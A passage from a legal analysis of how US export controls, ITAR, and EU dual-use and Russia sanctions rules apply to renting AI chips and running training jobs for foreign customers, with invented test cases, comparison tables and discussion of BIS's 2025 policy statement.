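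The statute is also stricter about weapons than about foreign military, security and intelligence services. The next section (50 USC 4813) requires licences for activities that may support the listed weapons, plants and maritime nuclear projects. The Commerce Department may notify people that they need a licence, and must refuse activities that would make a material contribution. These provisions do not mention military, security or intelligence services. When BIS added military intelligence in 2021, it relied on the list in section 4812 and on a general power to take other necessary action.

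### How BIS extended the section to chip factories in China

In October 2022 BIS put new controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A Chinese factory could still try to buy foreign tools that were not subject to the EAR and hire Americans to maintain them. Section 744.6 covered those Americans only if they knew they were supporting a listed end use. A technician who adjusts an etching machine does not know whether its chips will end up in a nuclear weapons laboratory or a telephone.

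BIS got round this with its power to notify people that they need a licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already allowed BIS to use this power "individually by specific notice or through amendment to the EAR". In October 2022 BIS amended the regulations to notify every US person at once that they needed a licence for certain work connected with chip production in China because that work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction.

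BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which revised the chip rules in October 2023, argued that advanced chips make very powerful supercomputers and AI models possible. These can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. On this reasoning, anyone who helps China make advanced chips may also be contributing to its weapons programs.

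This is a plausible forecast of what a government might do with its best computers, but it stretches a rule about supporting weapons programmes, because the same argument would apply to electricity or mathematics teaching. The statute's wording partly supports BIS's position, since it allows a notice when an activity "involves" the kinds of support it describes, and those include activities that "may support" a weapon. But the regulation covers an activity that "could involve" support, so it requires only a possibility that the activity involves something that may support a weapon.

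When BIS explained the October 2022 rules, it gave China's military modernisation at least as much weight as weapons of mass destruction. It probably based the notice to US persons on weapons of mass destruction because it had little choice. Congress did not add foreign military services to the statute until two months later, and the statutory power to give notice still covers only the weapons and nuclear projects.

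The notice changed what a person has to know. She no longer needs to know anything about a weapon, only certain facts about the item and the factory. In the version in force in August 2026, the notice covered three situations, all in countries in group D:5 or in Macau:

- The item is for developing or producing chips at a factory where a company headquartered in one of these places makes advanced chips.
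- The item is of a kind used in chipmaking, and the person does not know whether such a company's factory makes advanced chips.
- The item is one of certain specified types of chipmaking equipment or related software and technology, whatever its use.

In each case the items are outside the EAR, but a US person still needs a licence to ship them, facilitate the shipment or service them. BIS expects her to do some research on the factory, for example by checking public information and market data, so she cannot avoid the requirement by not asking about it.

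The restriction originally applied only to China and Macau. In October 2023, BIS extended the licensing rules for chipmaking equipment to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS also narrowed the restrictions on US persons to avoid unintended effects.

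The current text applies to people who authorise a delivery, carry it out or service the equipment, but not to clerical staff who only arrange the shipment. It does not cover assembly, testing and packaging that leave the chip's technology level unchanged. It also exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in countries that cooperate closely on export controls, unless owners from a D:5 country or Macau hold a majority of the company. An American technician employed by a Japanese toolmaker can therefore install its machine in an advanced Chinese factory without a licence under this notice, but she needs one if the factory employs her.

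All of this concerns making chips. A company that rents finished chips to a Chinese customer is not supplying or servicing a chip factory, and as of August 2026 section 744.6 contained no similar notice about rented compute. The notice does show that BIS has been willing to replace the requirement to know about a weapon with a requirement to know something much easier to establish, such as what a factory produces and where its owner is headquartered.

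### What BIS proposed in July 2024

After Congress widened the statute, BIS had a firmer basis for controlling help to foreign armies and spy agencies. In July 2024, it proposed replacing the military-intelligence entry in section 744.6 with three broader ones.

The most straightforward covered support for "military end users" from D:5 countries or Macau. These would include the armed services, the national guard, and anyone performing the same functions, such as mercenaries. An American would need a licence to carry out basic repairs on an army's dual-use equipment, or to help it buy such equipment from another country. (BIS said that it did not propose to regulate Americans who fight in foreign armies, which may be a matter for other agencies or the criminal law.)

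Another entry covered "military-production activity", so that an American could not avoid the rule by working for the army's suppliers. BIS gave the example of helping an electronics company in one of these countries develop certain chips that the country's armed services had ordered. For ordinary dual-use items like these, the rule would apply only if the American knew that they were ultimately for a military end user.

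The entry on intelligence agencies went furthest. It covered civilian and military agencies from 45 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, as well as private bodies working for them. BIS listed "information technology services to support ordinary business activities" among the help that would need a licence. The purpose of the work would not have mattered, so a provider that knowingly rented ordinary office computing to such an agency could hardly have argued that the work was unrelated to espionage. The entry depended on who the customer was, and such a control suits a cloud provider better than one that depends on what the customer's computation is for.

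BIS recognised that it can be hard to tell who supports a foreign army. It therefore proposed to restrict US persons from helping "military-support end users" (companies that assist military work) only if it had named them on its Entity List, a published list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. The restriction would cover only help connected with the items specified in the company's listing. The general rule on military end users, by contrast, would have required people to check for themselves whether it applied. BIS estimated that the whole proposal would produce about 150 extra submissions, which suggests that it expected few licence applications.

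A companion proposal dealt with foreign security services, such as national police. As of 13 August 2026, section 744.6 included neither set of changes and still had the old entry on military intelligence. The 2024 proposals had also reserved section 744.24 for the new control on intelligence agencies, but in November 2026 BIS used that number for its remote access rule. It therefore seems unlikely that BIS still plans to adopt the proposals in their original form.

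### What the May 2025 statement requires

On 13 May 2025, BIS applied the existing section to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The two-page statement explains how BIS thinks the catch-all controls apply when someone uses advanced chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS describes it as an update to earlier advisory opinions, and it adds nothing to the text of the regulations.

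It gives three examples of conduct that may require a licence:

- A company exports or transfers advanced chips to someone, such as a foreign IaaS provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for one of these companies.
- An IaaS provider already has the chips, and their end use or end user changes so that they will train models for one of these companies.
- A US person provides support, or performs any contract, service or employment, knowing that it will be used for, or may assist, the training of models for one of these companies.

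The sentence introducing the three examples sets a condition for all of them. The activities may require a licence when there is knowledge that the model will serve a military-intelligence purpose or organisation, or work on weapons of mass destruction. A summary that omits this condition makes the statement sound far more restrictive than it is. The example about US persons, for instance, would seem to require a licence for almost any American who helps a Chinese company train a model, including an engineer on its payroll or an American cloud provider.

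An American who tunes a customer service chatbot for a Chinese retailer knows that she is training a model for a company headquartered in China, but the statement does not require her to get a licence unless she also knows of a listed use. If she learns that a Chinese military intelligence unit has ordered a model for sorting satellite photographs, she needs a licence to train it.

The condition is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a Chinese developer plans to release a model that anyone can download, and an American provider thinks it quite likely that some military intelligence analyst will use it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the provider arguably knows. But BIS does not explain in the statement whether incidental use by one agency among millions of other users is enough. If it were, the condition would exclude very few capable models, and BIS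 would have had little reason to include it.

The examples also differ in the kinds of compute service they cover. The example about exports describes an IaaS provider that will itself "conduct training" for the customer, which sounds more like managed training than a bare rental. The example about US persons is broader, because renting out the chips may assist training that the customer conducts. All three examples are about training rather than running a finished model, although section 744.6 itself does not distinguish between the two.

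BIS told companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would require them to get a licence, and referred them to separate guidance on warning signs. In 2009 it told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask about its customers' nationality, but by 2025 it treated the location of a customer's headquarters as one of the relevant facts.

BIS also warned in the statement that it might put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for these companies, even if the parties had broken no rule. This threat goes beyond the licence requirement. A data centre operator in Malaysia that depends on American chips has good reason to fear being listed, whatever it knows about the model, so the statement may deter it more than the law that the statement interprets.

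### How the arms rules regulate services directly

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, control assistance more directly. They cover the military items on the US Munitions List, known as "defence articles". Under 22 CFR 120.32, helping a foreign person to design, make, repair or use a defence article is a "defence service", and a US person generally needs the State Department's approval to provide one.

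The approval requirement depends on the subject of the help, which the person giving it will almost certainly know. An American who helps a friendly army overhaul its tanks has to apply even if she knows that the tanks are for a legitimate use. Under section 744.6, by contrast, an engineer can do the same work for two customers and need a licence for only one of them, because of what she knows about their plans.

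The ITAR also regulate brokering. Part 129 has its own registration and licensing requirements for people who arrange arms deals. BIS noted in 2024 that these requirements cover an American who brokers semi-automatic firearms, even though most such firearms are on the Commerce Control List and not the Munitions List. The brokering rules exclude purely administrative help, such as providing office space or translation, and exempt ordinary carriers from registration. BIS borrowed both ideas to limit the definition of support in its own proposal.

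One project can involve both the State Department and BIS. In an example from the BIS proposal, an American has the State Department's approval to help a foreign defence contractor fit a foreign-made, dual-use thermal camera to a combat vehicle for the army of a D:5 country. Fitting the camera is a defence service, but arranging its sale to the contractor would have needed a separate BIS licence under the proposed rules. BIS therefore proposed a general authorisation for support that an approved defence service requires.

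AI chips are on the Commerce Control List, so the hardware alone does not make renting them out a defence service. Most of the ITAR's controls on services apply only if the customer's project involves a defence article.

In July 2024 the State Department proposed loosening that connection in a rule published alongside the BIS one. The rule would treat some assistance to foreign military forces and intelligence agencies as a defence service. Assistance with intelligence work could count even if it involved no defence article. BIS would control some routine help that the State Department left out. An American contractor that analysed intercepted messages for an intelligence agency in one of the 45 countries would apply to the State Department for permission, while one that maintained the agency's payroll system would apply to BIS.

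## How do sanctions ban the sale of computing services?

Sanctions can forbid a service because of who would receive it, whereas the EU's controls on technical assistance and brokering, and the American control on support, depend on what the help is for. Sanctions restrict dealings with a country, its government, or particular companies and people, usually to weaken them or press them to change their conduct. They can apply even if the service involves no listed item and the supplier knows of no weapon. For example, EU law has forbidden accountants to keep the books of Russian companies since June 2022, whatever those companies make.

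Some sanctions apply to named companies. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) forbids any transaction with Russian companies that the Council of the European Union lists for benefiting from the seizure of foreign-owned businesses, with a few exceptions, such as food, medicine and court cases. A European cloud company therefore could not rent servers to a listed firm unless an exception applied.

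Other sanctions forbid supplying one kind of service to a whole country. In June 2024, the US Treasury banned the supply of certain IT and cloud services to Russia. The EU bans a longer list of services to Russia under Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, and since November 2025 that list has included renting out AI chips.

### The American ban on IT and cloud services

In April 2022 the President issued Executive Order 14071 in response to Russia's war in Ukraine. It lets the Treasury, in consultation with the State Department, choose categories of services to ban. Nobody may supply those services to Russia from the United States, and US persons may not supply them to Russia from anywhere. The Treasury can add a service by issuing a short notice called a determination, without a new law from Congress.

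The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued one on 12 June 2024 and gave suppliers three months to comply. The text, in OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024), covers:

- IT consultancy and design services;
- IT support and cloud-based services for two kinds of software, which companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products.

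The business software includes programs for managing customers and supply chains, according to *Sweeping New US Sanctions and Export Controls Intensify Pressure on Russia* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick. OFAC said the ban supported G7 efforts to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on western IT systems. But the ban applies to services for any person located in Russia, so civilian businesses such as bakeries also lose their supply chain software.

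OFAC defines cloud-based services as including the supply of software over the internet, even when the program stays on the supplier's machines. The definition therefore covers the kind of remote use that BIS did not count as an export in its 2014 letter. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that in June 2024 BIS also announced new licence requirements for sending the same business and design software to users in Russia. The BIS rule covers sending the customer a copy of the software, while OFAC's covers letting the customer use it remotely. A government could similarly pair a control on AI chips with a ban on renting them.

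The determination itself does not stop an American provider from renting AI chips to a company in Moscow that trains its own model on them, because the provider is not supplying a cloud service for either kind of listed software. It is less clear whether the provider's engineers may help. IT support is banned only for the listed software, while IT consultancy and design are banned for any software. The two categories are hard to separate, because OFAC describes support as technical expertise to solve a client's problems with software, hardware or a whole computer system, and Orrick describes consultancy and design in almost the same words. An engineer who restarts a stalled training job is probably giving support, and one who plans the customer's system is probably doing design, but managed training involves both.

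The determination excludes three kinds of service from the ban: services to Russian entities that a US person owns or controls; services for closing or selling an entity that no Russian person owns or controls; and services for software that the Commerce Department has authorised for Russia, or would authorise if the software were under its rules. It has no exclusion for civil society groups or for communications, so a supplier in those fields would need some other legal exemption or authorisation. OFAC can license any of the banned services, and the determination does not limit its grounds for doing so.

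### How the EU came to ban renting out AI chips

Regulation 833/2014 contains many of the EU's economic sanctions on Russia. Its Article 5n began in June 2022 as a ban on accounting, management consulting and public relations services. In October 2022 the EU added legal advice, engineering and IT consultancy. It later added certain business and design software.

The ban on IT consultancy follows a 1991 United Nations classification and covers designing systems, writing and debugging programs, maintaining software and helping to install hardware. Cloud services generally fall outside the ban, according to the European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of answers to suppliers' questions. On that reading, Article 5n barred a provider in Frankfurt from debugging a Russian company's training code in 2024, but not from renting the company the chips to run that code.

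The EU closed this gap in its nineteenth package of sanctions, adopted on 23 October 2025. Two new entries in Article 5n, which took effect on 25 November 2025, cover:

- AI services, which means giving customers the use of models or of "platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference";
- high-performance computing, including "access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing", and quantum computing services.

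The European Commission explains both entries mainly by example. The entry on AI covers chatbots and translation models that the provider hosts, and platforms on which a customer can train a model from scratch, adapt an existing one or run its own. Running a finished model is called inference. The Commission abbreviates "inference as a service" to IaaS, which should not be confused with infrastructure as a service. The entry on high-performance computing covers selling time on a supercomputer and renting out virtual machines or whole "bare metal" servers powered by graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI.

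Together, the entries cover nearly every way of selling AI compute, from basic rental to managed training. The older ban on IT consultancy would usually also cover the engineers who set up a customer's training job. Ordinary web hosting for a private company is still outside the ban.

The Commission says the aim is to keep "large-scale computational power" from Russia, but neither the entry nor the guidance sets a minimum scale. A furniture maker in Kazan that rents one GPU for an afternoon to design kitchens seems to be covered. The US chip controls, by contrast, apply only above set performance levels. The guidance does not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could exempt such small rentals. It would have difficulty exempting GPU rental in general, because the law mentions it expressly.

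The EU has similarly banned AI and high-performance computing services for Belarusian entities, as Hughes Hubbard's *European Union Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* reports. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union added managed security services, a category of cybersecurity work, to the list of banned services for Russia.

### Which customers and suppliers does the EU ban cover?

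Article 5n bans providing these services to the Russian government and companies and other organisations established in Russia. It does not cover individuals, so a student in Moscow can still rent a GPU in her own name. The American determination does cover individuals, because it applies to any person located in Russia.

A Russian company's foreign branch counts as established in Russia because it is legally part of the company. A subsidiary incorporated elsewhere does not, so a European provider may serve it unless the service is really for the benefit of the Russian parent. In the European Commission's example, legal advice to an EU subsidiary about leasing cars for its local staff is unlikely to benefit the parent, but advice on restructuring the whole group probably does.

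By the same reasoning, a Russian retailer's Dutch subsidiary could rent GPUs to plan deliveries in Rotterdam but not to train a model for the group's shops in Russia. The provider would often struggle to tell which job the subsidiary was running, because both might look the same from outside. The subsidiary could also send the finished model to Moscow over the internet.

The rules are stricter for the Russian government. Any service to it that Article 5n does not already ban needs prior authorisation, and the Commission counts even public utilities as services. A provider would therefore need permission to host a Russian ministry's website on ordinary processors. Since April 2026, services strictly necessary to run Russian embassies and consulates in the EU have been exempt.

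Article 5n applies to services supplied by companies established in the EU, including the subsidiaries of Russian firms, and by EU nationals wherever they live. A German engineer employed by a Russian company generally may not provide it with a banned service as part of her job. An EU company that supplies Russia through a subsidiary in another country may be providing the service indirectly, which is also forbidden.

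Article 5n also bans technical assistance, brokering and financing related to the banned services. It probably covers an agent in Antwerp who finds GPU time in Dubai for a Russian company, because she is brokering a service on its list. The EU's dual-use brokering control does not cover her, because the chips stay in Dubai.

### How can a provider get permission?

Under Article 5n, lawyers can represent Russian clients in court without a licence, and engineers can help in a public health emergency. The European Commission lists no comparable exemption for AI or high-performance computing, so a provider has to apply to a national authority. The authority may allow the service if it is needed for certain purposes, including:

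- the exclusive use of a Russian company that is owned or controlled, even jointly, by a company from the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland or a listed partner country;
- humanitarian work, or civil society work that directly promotes democracy, human rights or the rule of law in Russia;
- electronic communications services provided by EU telecommunications operators;
- contributions by Russian nationals to international open-source projects.

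Other grounds include energy supply, civil nuclear work and infrastructure critical to health or safety. The telecommunications ground also mentions data centre services in the EU, but it seems too closely tied to communications to help a company that only rents out GPUs.

An authorisation is valid only in the country that issued it, so a provider that plans to serve the same customer from Ireland and Finland must apply in both. Authorities can approve a bundle of similar services to one Russian client, but the Commission says the Regulation does not provide for general authorisations for a whole sector. Germany appears to take a more flexible view. VATupdate, a tax news site, reports that the German export control office has issued a "General Approval" for services under Article 5n.

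### Which words would work for rented compute?

The EU and US texts show that legislators can regulate compute as a service without treating its sale as the export of a chip or a model. Some of the wording would suit a narrower control better than the rest.

| Wording | Source | Effect on rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| "access to graphic processing unit-accelerated computing" | Article 5n | Covers a bare rental, but of any size and with any GPU |
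| "platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference" | Article 5n | Covers services that combine chips with tools for building or running models |
| "directly or indirectly" | Both | Helps to cover resellers and subsidiaries that pass the benefit to a banned customer |
| "from the United States, or by a United States person, wherever located" | US determination | Covers data centres in the United States and American companies abroad, but not a Japanese operator using American chips in Japan |
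| "established in Russia" | Article 5n | Omits most foreign subsidiaries |

The most useful part of these sanctions, as a model for controlling rented compute, is how they describe the service. Their descriptions of the customer would work badly against companies headquartered in China, which can rent compute through a subsidiary in Singapore or Tokyo. A control on rented compute would need to test where the customer's parent company is headquartered, as the US chip rules do.

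### What limits the use of sanctions?

Executive Order 14071 rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the President can use only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. The order covers services to Russia, so the Treasury could use it to ban GPU rental to Russian customers. To ban rental to Chinese customers, the President would need a different order and an emergency to base it on. Presidents have declared many emergencies, so this requirement is more a political obstacle than a legal one, but ordinary export licensing does not require an emergency.

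The EU can impose sanctions only if its member states unanimously agree on a foreign policy decision. Reaching agreement is slow, even on sanctions against Russia during the war. According to Gergondet's *EU adopts 20th package against Russia*, the Commission proposed the April 2026 package on 6 February, eleven weeks before the Council adopted it. When it passed, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said "we have finally broken the deadlock" (EEAS, *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*).

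The next package, in July, also needed the formal approval of all 27 member states, according to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). A news agency report in The Moscow Times, *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026), described that package as "watered-down" after weeks of negotiation. The EU would probably find it harder to agree on a ban aimed at China, a far larger trading partner. The EU's dual-use regulation, by contrast, is trade law, so member states can amend it by qualified majority with the European Parliament's consent.

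A ban on selling to all of a country's companies is easy for a cloud provider to apply, because it depends on who the customer is and seldom on what the computation is for. But for the same reason, it treats a supermarket forecasting demand for bread like a design bureau simulating a warhead. The EU can accept this with Russia because it is trying to weaken Russia's economy as well as its army.

Licensing does little to relax the EU ban, because harmless commercial use is not among the grounds for an authorisation. A Russian-owned supermarket could prove that its model only forecasts bread sales and still have no right to rent the chips. OFAC has more freedom to make exceptions, but if it had to examine each customer's project first, its system would be much like export licensing.

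## Do these provisions already cover selling compute or running a training job?

For an ordinary commercial customer in China, they mostly do not. They begin to matter when a provider knows, or learns from an authority, that the computing serves a weapon or a military intelligence body, and even then the EU and US rules apply to different people. Four invented cases show where the limits are:

- Case A: A cloud provider established in the EU rents 2,000 advanced chips in its EU data centre to a Chinese laboratory for six months. It knows of no military link.
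- Case B: Halfway through that rental, the national licensing authority informs the provider that the laboratory is using the chips to design a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. The provider keeps the service running.
- Case C: American engineers who live in Singapore work for a cloud company incorporated there. They set up and run a training job for a Chinese customer that they know serves Chinese military intelligence.
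- Case D: An agent in Germany finds a Chinese company some spare capacity in a Malaysian data centre and negotiates the contract for a commission. She knows of no forbidden use.

The provider in cases A and B supplies only computing capacity and has no American staff. The agent in case D is not American, and nobody involved is on a sanctions list.

These laws have up to five tests: whether the activity is a covered service, whether it concerns a covered item, whether its purpose is forbidden, whether the person knows enough about that purpose, and whether the person is within the law's jurisdiction. Section 744.6 of the American EAR has no item test for services, and sanctions on a whole country have no purpose test. The table gives each result and the tests that decide it.

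| Law | Case A: rental, no known military link | Case B: rental after the authority's letter | Case C: American engineers in Singapore | Case D: agent in Germany, chips in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical assistance | No. There is no forbidden purpose or knowledge of one. | Unclear. Purpose, knowledge and provider all fit, but the chips must be on the EU list and a bare rental may not be assistance. | No. The engineers neither live in the EU nor work from it. | No. Arranging a deal is not technical help, and there is no forbidden purpose. |
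| EU brokering | No. The chips are in the EU. | No. Nobody acts from the EU. | No. There is no forbidden purpose, and the chips probably have to move. |
| EAR section 744.6 | No. There is no US person, forbidden purpose or knowledge. | No. There is no US person. | Yes for the engineers, if the job may help military intelligence. No for their employer. | No. There is no US person, forbidden purpose or knowledge. |
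| ITAR | No. There is no defence article or US person. | No. There is no US person. | Only if the job involves a defence article. | No. There is no defence article. |
| Sanctions | No. The country-wide bans on compute do not cover China. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. | No, for the same reason. |

Case A is clear. Even if renting out chips is technical assistance, ordinary research is not one of the forbidden uses in Article 4(1) of the EU Regulation, and the EU-wide rules do not oblige the provider to check for them. The company that ships American chips to the provider may need a US licence because of customers like this laboratory, under the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, but that requirement applies to the chips. The harder questions are whether the EU list includes the chips, what "technical assistance" and "supply" mean, and how much the engineers in case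 C have to know.

### Are AI chips on the EU list?

The EU-wide controls on technical assistance and brokering apply only to items in Annex I, so a provider has to check whether its chips are listed there before applying the other tests.

The update published in November 2025 added entry 3A501.a.16 for certain "integrated circuits" and entry 4A507 for computers and assemblies that contain them, according to the European Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The American list has similar entries, 3A090 for advanced computing chips and 4A090 for machines containing them. The resemblance suggests that the EU had AI chips in mind, but the summary gives no performance thresholds.

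The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) gives the field programmable logic device, whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, as its example of the new advanced computing circuits. Most large AI models train on GPUs or similar chips instead. The example may not describe 3A501.a.16, though, because the Commission's summary has a separate new entry for equipment containing programmable devices.

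A chip missing from Annex I could still be on a member state's own control list. The European Commission published a compilation of these lists in July 2026, and any member state can use it to require authorisation for exports of items on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). But these national lists govern exports, so they do not bring a chip under the EU's control on technical assistance.

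The 2026 update to Annex I makes it much more likely that the EU list includes AI chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported in September that the additions included advanced computing chips with one or more "digital processing units". A GPU fits that description, but so do ordinary processors, so the entry presumably has a performance threshold that excludes them. The update took effect on 20 November 2026 (*Check your material master*, 2026, a guide from the customs software company AEB), one day after the American rule on remote access.

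Whole servers may be listed under an older entry in Annex I, 4A003, which covers very fast computers but measures their speed at 64-bit arithmetic. Scientific simulations often need that precision, but AI training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, so a machine can be very good at training models and still score modestly.

A provider that rents out the most powerful AI chips should now assume that at least some of them are listed in Annex I. If the chips in case B are not listed, the authority's letter has effect under Article 8 only if the provider's member state has extended the article to unlisted items.

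### Is renting compute technical assistance?

The best argument for including a rental is the wording of the definition. It covers support for repairs, development, testing, maintenance and other listed activities, as well as "any other technical service", and it expressly includes help by electronic means. Keeping 2,000 chips running for six months is technical work, because the provider's staff manage the power, cooling and network and replace chips that fail. This work is also maintenance of the items that the laboratory is using.

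Article 8 also fits the hardware fairly well. It requires the assistance to relate to a listed item, and that item to be for a forbidden use. A chip in the EU that runs missile simulations is for "use in connection with" developing a missile, and nothing in the article requires the item to be abroad. A supporter of this reading could add that it would be strange to control an hour of advice about a missile simulation but not the machines that run it for months.

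On the other hand, the definition's examples of assistance are instruction, advice, training, passing on working knowledge or skills, and consulting, all of which involve an expert contributing knowledge to somebody else's work. A laboratory that rents only computing capacity uses its own software and experts, and gets results but no new skills. Courts often interpret general words at the end of a list in light of the specific words before them, so "any other technical service" could mean only services in which an expert contributes knowledge.

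The phrase "technical assistance related to" an item also suggests help with the item, such as fixing it or explaining how to use it. Renting lets the customer use the item itself. If that counted as technical assistance, a German workshop that let a foreign customer run jobs on its machine tool would be providing it, even if the workshop taught the customer nothing. The provider's staff do maintain the chips, but they are looking after their employer's property.

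The sanctions on Russia give some support to the narrower reading. Article 5n, the EU's ban on selling services to Russia, lists access to GPU computing as a service and separately forbids technical assistance related to the banned services. Its drafters evidently thought of the two as different. This is not decisive, because sanctions drafters often use overlapping terms to avoid gaps.

The narrower reading seems better for a bare rental. The choice hardly matters for managed training, because staff who plan how to divide a model among 2,000 chips, or find out why it has stopped learning, are giving technical support under either reading. Many real contracts fall in between. An on-call engineer who once helps the laboratory restart a stalled simulation has given technical support, even if the rest of the contract is for bare capacity, whereas software that restarts the job automatically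 is much closer to being part of the machine.

The Regulation does not settle the point. The European Parliament and Council mentioned the cloud in its preamble when they called for general licences or "harmonised interpretations" for some transmissions of software and technology. Those measures would help a European manufacturer that stores controlled drawings on a foreign server, but a foreign laboratory using European chips is a different problem. Cloud companies can ask for a clear rule through the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, part of its evaluation of the Regulation. Guidance from the Commission or a national authority would help them, but it would not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Regulation means.

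### What happens when the authority writes to the provider?

The timing in case B shows one advantage of controlling a service. If an authority learns about a missile after a machine tool has reached the factory, an export licence is of little use. A rental is ongoing, so the authority can still act on the remaining three months, though it cannot recover the results the laboratory has already downloaded.

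Three of the five tests are easily met. Article 4(1) covers the development of missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, the company knows of this use from the letter, and a company established in the EU that serves a customer abroad is a provider. If the chips are in Annex I and a rental is technical assistance, the provider needs an authorisation to continue. If a rental is not technical assistance, the letter does not change that. The provider would still take a serious risk by continuing, since the authority that wrote the letter presumably thinks it has the power to stop the service.

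The answer could be different for a conventional anti-ship missile that cannot deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because it would come under the rules on military end use. Under those rules, the authority would probably have to argue that a cluster of chips is "production, test or analytical equipment". The destination or purchasing country must also be under an arms embargo. Under the Regulation's definition, which EU Monitor reproduces, an EU embargo counts only if it rests on a Council decision or common position.

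The EU's embargo on China comes from a political declaration by European leaders in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. On a strict reading, that declaration does not count. The provider could then rent chips to the missile's designers without an authorisation under Article 8, even if a rental is assistance and the chips are on the list. This gap looks like a drafting accident, and a national authority might well resist the strict reading, but the gap matters a great deal for a control that the EU would want to use against military AI in China.

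The results may cause the provider a separate problem. Design data for a missile could be listed technology, and sending listed technology out of the EU electronically is an export that needs an authorisation, whether or not anyone has written a letter. But it is unclear who the exporter is when the laboratory downloads its own results. In 2009, BIS suggested that there might be no exporter under US rules. Under the EU definition, the exporter is normally the person who decides to transmit the technology, which here seems to be the laboratory.

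It also provides that when the right to dispose of an item belongs to someone outside the EU under "the contract on which the export is based", the exporter is the contracting party in the EU. The laboratory owns its results, and the provider is the only party to the contract in the EU, so an authority could try to treat the provider as the exporter. The provider would answer that its contract is for computing and that no export is "based" on it. That seems the more natural reading, especially if the provider cannot see the data, but a provider that has received a letter about a missile could rely on it less safely.

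A Chinese laboratory that expected an authority to intervene could rent the chips through a subsidiary in Tokyo. Article 8 exempts assistance "towards a resident" of Japan and the other friendly countries, even after an authority has written to the provider. The authority might argue that the provider is really assisting the parent in China, but Article 8, unlike the Russia sanctions, does not expressly cover services provided indirectly.

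National law may be stricter. For example, a notice from the European Commission (2026) refers to a Flemish decree of December 2025 that regulates technical assistance as well as exports, so a provider in Antwerp would have to check both the decree and Article 8.

The case is simpler if the provider employs an American, because section 744.6 applies to her whether or not the EU regards the rental as technical assistance. Once she learns of the letter, she knows that her work may assist a missile project in China, and she generally needs a licence from BIS before doing any more of it. If she helps design the missile rather than keeping the chips running, she may instead be providing a defence service under the ITAR and need approval from the State Department. Her European colleagues would not need approval from either agency.

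### What do the engineers in Singapore have to know?

In the US, BIS has treated computing capacity as a service since 2009. Section 744.6 covers services that "may assist or benefit" a listed end user, so renting out computing capacity alone counts as support, just as running a managed training job does. The difficult question in case C is what the engineers know about the customer's plans.

Suppose the customer is a private company with many clients, one of which is a Chinese military intelligence unit. If the engineers know that the model is for the unit, they need a licence. If the model is for a supermarket, the answer is less obvious. The experience and income from that contract might make the company a better supplier to the unit, which in a loose sense would "benefit" an end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 statement on AI training more sensibly tied the licence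 requirement to knowledge that the model itself will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The engineers might know about the military client but not what the model is for. Failing to ask would be risky, because BIS can treat ignored warning signs as knowledge. An engineer who saw that the training data were labelled photographs of airfields, and asked no questions, would find it hard to claim ignorance.

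The engineers' employer is a Singapore company, so section 744.6 does not bind it. It could give the job to non-American engineers, but if it uses American chips it may still need its own licence, because using those chips for a model it knows is for military intelligence may count as a transfer. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* (2025) notes that earlier rules and guidance mentioned only American IaaS providers, while this statement mentions foreign ones. The firm also reads the statement as applying even when no item on the Commerce Control List is involved. That reading is right for the engineers' own work, but the statement's examples of exports and transfers concern advanced chips, so whether the employer needs a licence depends on which chips it uses.

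Switching to Chinese chips might not help either. According to A&O Shearman, BIS also warned that anyone who uses an advanced AI chip from a company headquartered in China may be breaking US rules. BIS reasoned that such chips were probably designed or made with American technology exported without a licence. This theory extends American control as far as a Singapore company running Chinese hardware for a Chinese customer. The guidance documents are not official rules, as A&O Shearman points out, but they would still worry a company that wants to keep buying American products.

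The ITAR would apply only if the engineers were helping with a defence article. A model that sorts commercial satellite photographs for analysts probably doesn't qualify, while one designed for a missile's guidance system is much more likely to. If a model did qualify, the engineers would apply to the State Department instead of BIS.

This project clearly requires an American licence but may not need a European one, even if one of the engineers lived in Munich and had come to Singapore for the work. She would be a provider of technical assistance, and her work would be technical support. But Article 4(1) does not mention intelligence work, so the authorities would have to show that the chips were for a military end use in the narrow European sense. They would also face again the question of whether China is under an arms embargo.

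### Can an agent broker the supply of a chip that never moves?

Like a broker, the agent in case D finds a supplier, negotiates terms and takes a commission. Under EU law, brokering includes arranging the "purchase, sale or supply" of dual-use items between two countries outside the EU. She works from inside the EU, and Malaysia and China are both outside it. If "supply" includes a rental, her work seems to meet every condition except the one on purpose.

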